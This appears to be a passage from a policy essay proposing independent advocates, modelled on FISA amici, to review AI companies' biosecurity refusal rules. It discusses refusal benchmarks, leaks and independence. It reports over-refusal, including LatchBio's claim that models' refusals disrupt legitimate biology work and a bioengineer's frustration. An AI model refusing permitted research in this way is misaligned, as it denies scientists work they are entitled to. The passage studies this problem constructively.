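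SecureBio has done this from outside the companies. Fifteen experts with doctoral-level training wrote 542 prompts and agreed on them over three rounds. Models should refuse to answer 398 of the prompts for the general public, but should answer 149 of those for verified researchers. They should answer the remaining 144 for everyone. SecureBio tested 52 models from ten developers, and the share of hazardous prompts they refused ranged from under 10% to nearly all.

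The results for harmless prompts suggest that over-blocking is uncommon. Almost every model answered almost all of them, and the worst answered 75%. The prompts that models wrongly refused were usually close to a dangerous subject.

Still, 144 prompts are too few to settle a dispute like the invented one. If Rule A blocked 2% of them and Rule B 0.5%, that would be about three prompts against one, a difference that could easily be chance. Refusals may also disrupt scientists' work in ways that single questions don't capture. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* introduces a separate test for AI agents, which can plan experiments and interpret data, and says that current refusals disrupt legitimate work. It quotes a bioengineer, Patrick Boyle, who called his daily experience with the leading models "one of frustration". LatchBio sells software to biologists and Boyle is one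 user, so this is weaker evidence than SecureBio's, but it is a good reason to test the rules on real research tasks too.

SecureBio also found that making a model more cautious doesn't always make it less useful. Gemini began refusing more of the hazardous prompts but answered the harmless ones as before. Instead of defending Rule B, an advocate who could run tests might therefore do better to propose a new rule, perhaps one that catches 95 dangerous requests and blocks only 1% of the harmless ones. A FISA amicus can also suggest a new condition, but she can't quickly test it on past cases.

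Testing has limits because the experts who write the prompts also decide which ones count as dangerous, and they could be wrong. Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* describes a researcher who wanted help with a grant proposal to make a virus more transmissible. Anthropic blocked the request, while accepting that such work can also help people develop vaccines. A test would count that block as a false positive if the experts had labelled the request harmless, and as a success if they had labelled it dangerous. An advocate would therefore need to be able to dispute the labels as well as the results.

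### Too few experts, and too close to the companies

Few people understand both biological weapons and AI filters, and many of them work for AI companies or hope to. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) describes a related trade-off, in which more independent reviewers of safety arguments may have less time and less practical experience with the models. The FISA court had a similar problem when it chose Preston Burton as its first outsider in 2015. Burton was best known for defending famous clients and accused spies, and The Intercept (2015) suggested that the court may have chosen him partly because lawyers in espionage cases need a clearance.

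The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* suggests that US government-funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, could assess advanced models. Their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they don't depend on AI companies for money and would make good independent testers. But they might be less eager to advocate for scientists, because much of their work is for national security agencies.

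For biology rules, the shortage of qualified advocates is probably less serious than it looks. An advocate doesn't have to know how to build a classifier, because the company's staff can run the tests she asks for. She has to recognise legitimate research and explain why a rule obstructs it, which a recently retired virologist could do. The workload also seems manageable. The six reviewers of DeepMind's argument each spent about a day a week on it for three months, which adds up to roughly four months of one person's time. Paying the advocate is a harder problem, because she may want the company that pays her to hire her again. Several companies could pay into a common fund, and someone other than the companies could choose the advocates.

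### Leaks and clues

Every additional reader could leak the criteria. But Anthropic already gives its unredacted risk reports to at least 200 employees, so two or three advocates would add little to the number of people who could leak one. Its policy also says it won't withhold parts of a report from outside reviewers merely to reduce the risk of a leak. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) thanks Google, Meta and OpenAI, as well as Anthropic, for access to information that isn't public.

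This reply is weaker for the most sensitive biology rules, which far fewer than 200 people may have seen. The advocate could review those rules at the company's offices, on its computers, and leave her notes there. The company could also withhold the few details that would help someone make a weapon and let her argue from test results. She would have some of the disadvantages of an amicus who can't see the full file, but many arguments about over-blocking don't need those details.

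Published decisions could reveal the boundary even if nobody leaks it. One summary may be harmless, but ten over two years might let a patient reader work out which subjects the company worries about most. Publication adds less risk than it otherwise would because people can already learn something about the boundary by using the model and seeing what it refuses. SecureBio publishes results for many models but gives its prompts only to AI developers and verified biosecurity researchers, which seems sensible.

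De Mooy offers export controls as a precedent. For decades the US government has published thresholds, such as the length of an encryption key, so companies know when the rules apply, while keeping its methods of assessment classified. The comparison is imperfect because a precise biology rule could help someone make a weapon, whereas knowing the permitted length of a key doesn't help anyone break a code. The company could avoid most of the danger by publishing decisions in batches, grouped under broad subjects it has already named, such as virology. It would still have to withhold almost all the detail of a few decisions.

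### Who would speak for the public

An advocate for scientists' access might neglect everyone else's safety. In one sense that would be her job, just as a defence lawyer's job is to neglect the case for conviction. The decision-maker would also hear from safety testers, who already look for dangerous requests that get through.

But an AI company may not oppose an advocate for access as firmly as the government opposes a FISA amicus. The government wants the surveillance it requests, while the company's interests are mixed. It fears a disaster, but it also earns money from biologists and loses them to competitors when its filters are too strict. Its managers might be happy to lose to the advocate, and could then tell critics that an independent expert had made them loosen the rule. No one in the review would be concerned only with the safety of the people a biological weapon would kill.

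So an advocate for access should not appear alone. The company could appoint a second advocate to argue for caution, or require a tester from a government institute to answer the advocate for access in writing before anyone loosens a rule. Either would cost more and take longer. Any advocate should be free to concede, as Burton did when he agreed with the government about the old phone records. If the advocate for access reads the five requests that Rule B misses and finds them frightening, she should tell the decision-maker.
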